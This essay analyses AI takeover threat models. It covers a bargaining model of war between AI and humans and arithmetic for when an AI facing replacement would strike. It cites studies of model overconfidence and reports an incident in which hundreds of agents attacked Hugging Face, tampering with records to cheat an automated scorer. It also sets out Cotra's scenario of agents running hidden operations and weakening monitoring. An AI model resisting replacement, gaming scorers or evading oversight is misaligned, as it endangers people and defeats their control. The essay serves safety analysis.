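In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to examine how power shifts affect the chance of war. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because bargaining would be irrelevant to them, as it is to a person who steps on an anthill.

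He gives three reasons why the two sides might fail to reach a settlement. They may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. AI capabilities may also rise so quickly that neither side can trust a settlement to last. And the two sides may lack focal points, the obvious limits that each expects the other to respect. For example, states can agree to spare each other's cities, but this limit may not work with an AI because it may not have any.

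If AI is growing more powerful, humanity is the declining side in Fearon's model, so people may have a reason to strike first. They might be able to do so with little loss by shutting a system down while it is still weak. The AI could not credibly promise restraint, so it would have a reason to hide its growth. That would make it harder for people to know who would win.

Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. A cap would address the commitment problem most directly, since promises are easier to trust when the balance of power is stable. A cap would not help against a system that had already grown strong in secret.

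A particular AI may still have little time to act even as AI in general advances, because developers often replace their leading models within months. Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of winning if it strikes today and would have a 30 percent chance next year, but there is a 90 percent chance that its developers will replace it first. If replacement is as bad for it as defeat, waiting gives it only a 0.1 × 30 = 3 percent chance of winning, so it strikes now even though it will probably lose.

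The result changes if the system expects its successor to share some of its aims. Suppose it rates victory at 100, defeat at 0 and replacement at 20. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, compared with 5 for striking, so it waits. Developers could investigate this in a controlled test by telling a model that they were about to replace it and seeing whether it took more risks. But the test could miss a system patient enough to be dangerous, because such a system might also recognize that it was being tested.

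### Whether an AI would misjudge its chances

Premature attacks that fail visibly would give people some warning and a chance to learn. Many weaker systems will exist before one can win, and some may attack too early because they expect to be replaced or overrate their chances. A larger number of systems makes an early attack more likely. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking too early, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same judgments, however, so the real figure would probably be lower.

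The hope also depends on people noticing, understanding and acting on the failures. Yudkowsky objects that lessons from weak systems may not apply to the first one able to kill everybody. AI systems could also learn from the failures, since their training data would include reports of what went wrong.

Current models are overconfident, at least at programming. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short coding tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

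In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too much work. After failing, some learned to turn down more contracts, especially Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Even so, all of them still expected to succeed more than half the time.

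*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had each model judge work done by a copy of itself on 100 harder tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Consulting other models might not help much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. Telling a model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. But Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated its success rate when it was three-quarters of the way through its tasks, with an average estimate of 17 percent.

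It is unclear whether more capable models estimate their own success more accurately. Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer and larger models, although the Claude models were improving. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reported that the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 and 41.

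Developers have a commercial reason to close the gap, because an agent that expects to fail can ask for help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that such an agent report, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits some of the risks from hostile AI for now, but that self-knowledge could improve quickly. An AI that was better at predicting failure would be more useful to its owners and, if hostile, better at waiting until it was likely to succeed.

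None of these experiments involved an opponent who was trying to win. Programming tasks also give quick feedback, which an AI would not get on a plan to seize power. It might judge its own code very accurately but, like Schlieffen, have no experience of world conquest.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged their situation too. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They soon found a general method for getting the right answers, but they thought an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Most joined the attack at least partly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have succeeded by submitting their answers.

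Some agents also wrongly predicted, on little evidence, when their computing environments would restart. Others were more careful, and one abandoned an experiment after estimating that it was more likely to ruin the agent's own task than to help. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

The report shows that hundreds of agents can work together on an attack that nobody ordered and that they recognize as out of bounds. This supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate, at least when most of them are copies of one model. But one researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, which may have encouraged the behavior.

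The agents wanted good scores, and the report does not show that they were planning to defeat anyone. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tampered with records to fool the scorer. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. The incident also does not show whether such agents would hide an aim for years and wait for better odds.

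Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she speaks only for herself. She feels the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She agrees that the agents were not playing a long game, but thinks they could have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. She is not sure there will be another warning this clear. A reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. That is a fair description of their motive, but not very reassuring, because they attacked a real company for a test score.

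The incident gives some support to the hope of early warnings, because people noticed the attack and cut the agents off within days. The hope will have stronger support if companies change how they train and contain their systems after failures like this one. It will look much weaker if investigators later find a well-hidden attempt only by luck.

### After a failed first blow

A government whose first attack fails still has an army and can change its strategy. Germany fought on for four years after its defeat at the Marne, and Russia turned to a strategy of exhaustion after failing to take Kyiv. An AI might have fewer options after a failed attack, because people could switch off the computers it runs on. To do that, they would have to know that an AI had attacked them, find all its copies and be able to manage without it. A shutdown would also do more harm as companies and armies hand more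 of their work to AI.

The takeover that Cotra fears begins inside an AI company, without an open attack. Agents would first keep a hidden operation running there, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They would then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would increasingly rely on them for its work, and governments and armies might come to depend on its systems. The agents could seize power by force only after that.

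Friction and human recovery are good reasons to doubt a plan that has to succeed in a single day. They count for less against a takeover that could survive many small failures, and they hardly apply to gradual disempowerment, in which nobody attacks. If an AI tried to seize power in one stroke and failed, that would refute the claim that it could take over quickly, but people could still lose control later to the same system or its successors.
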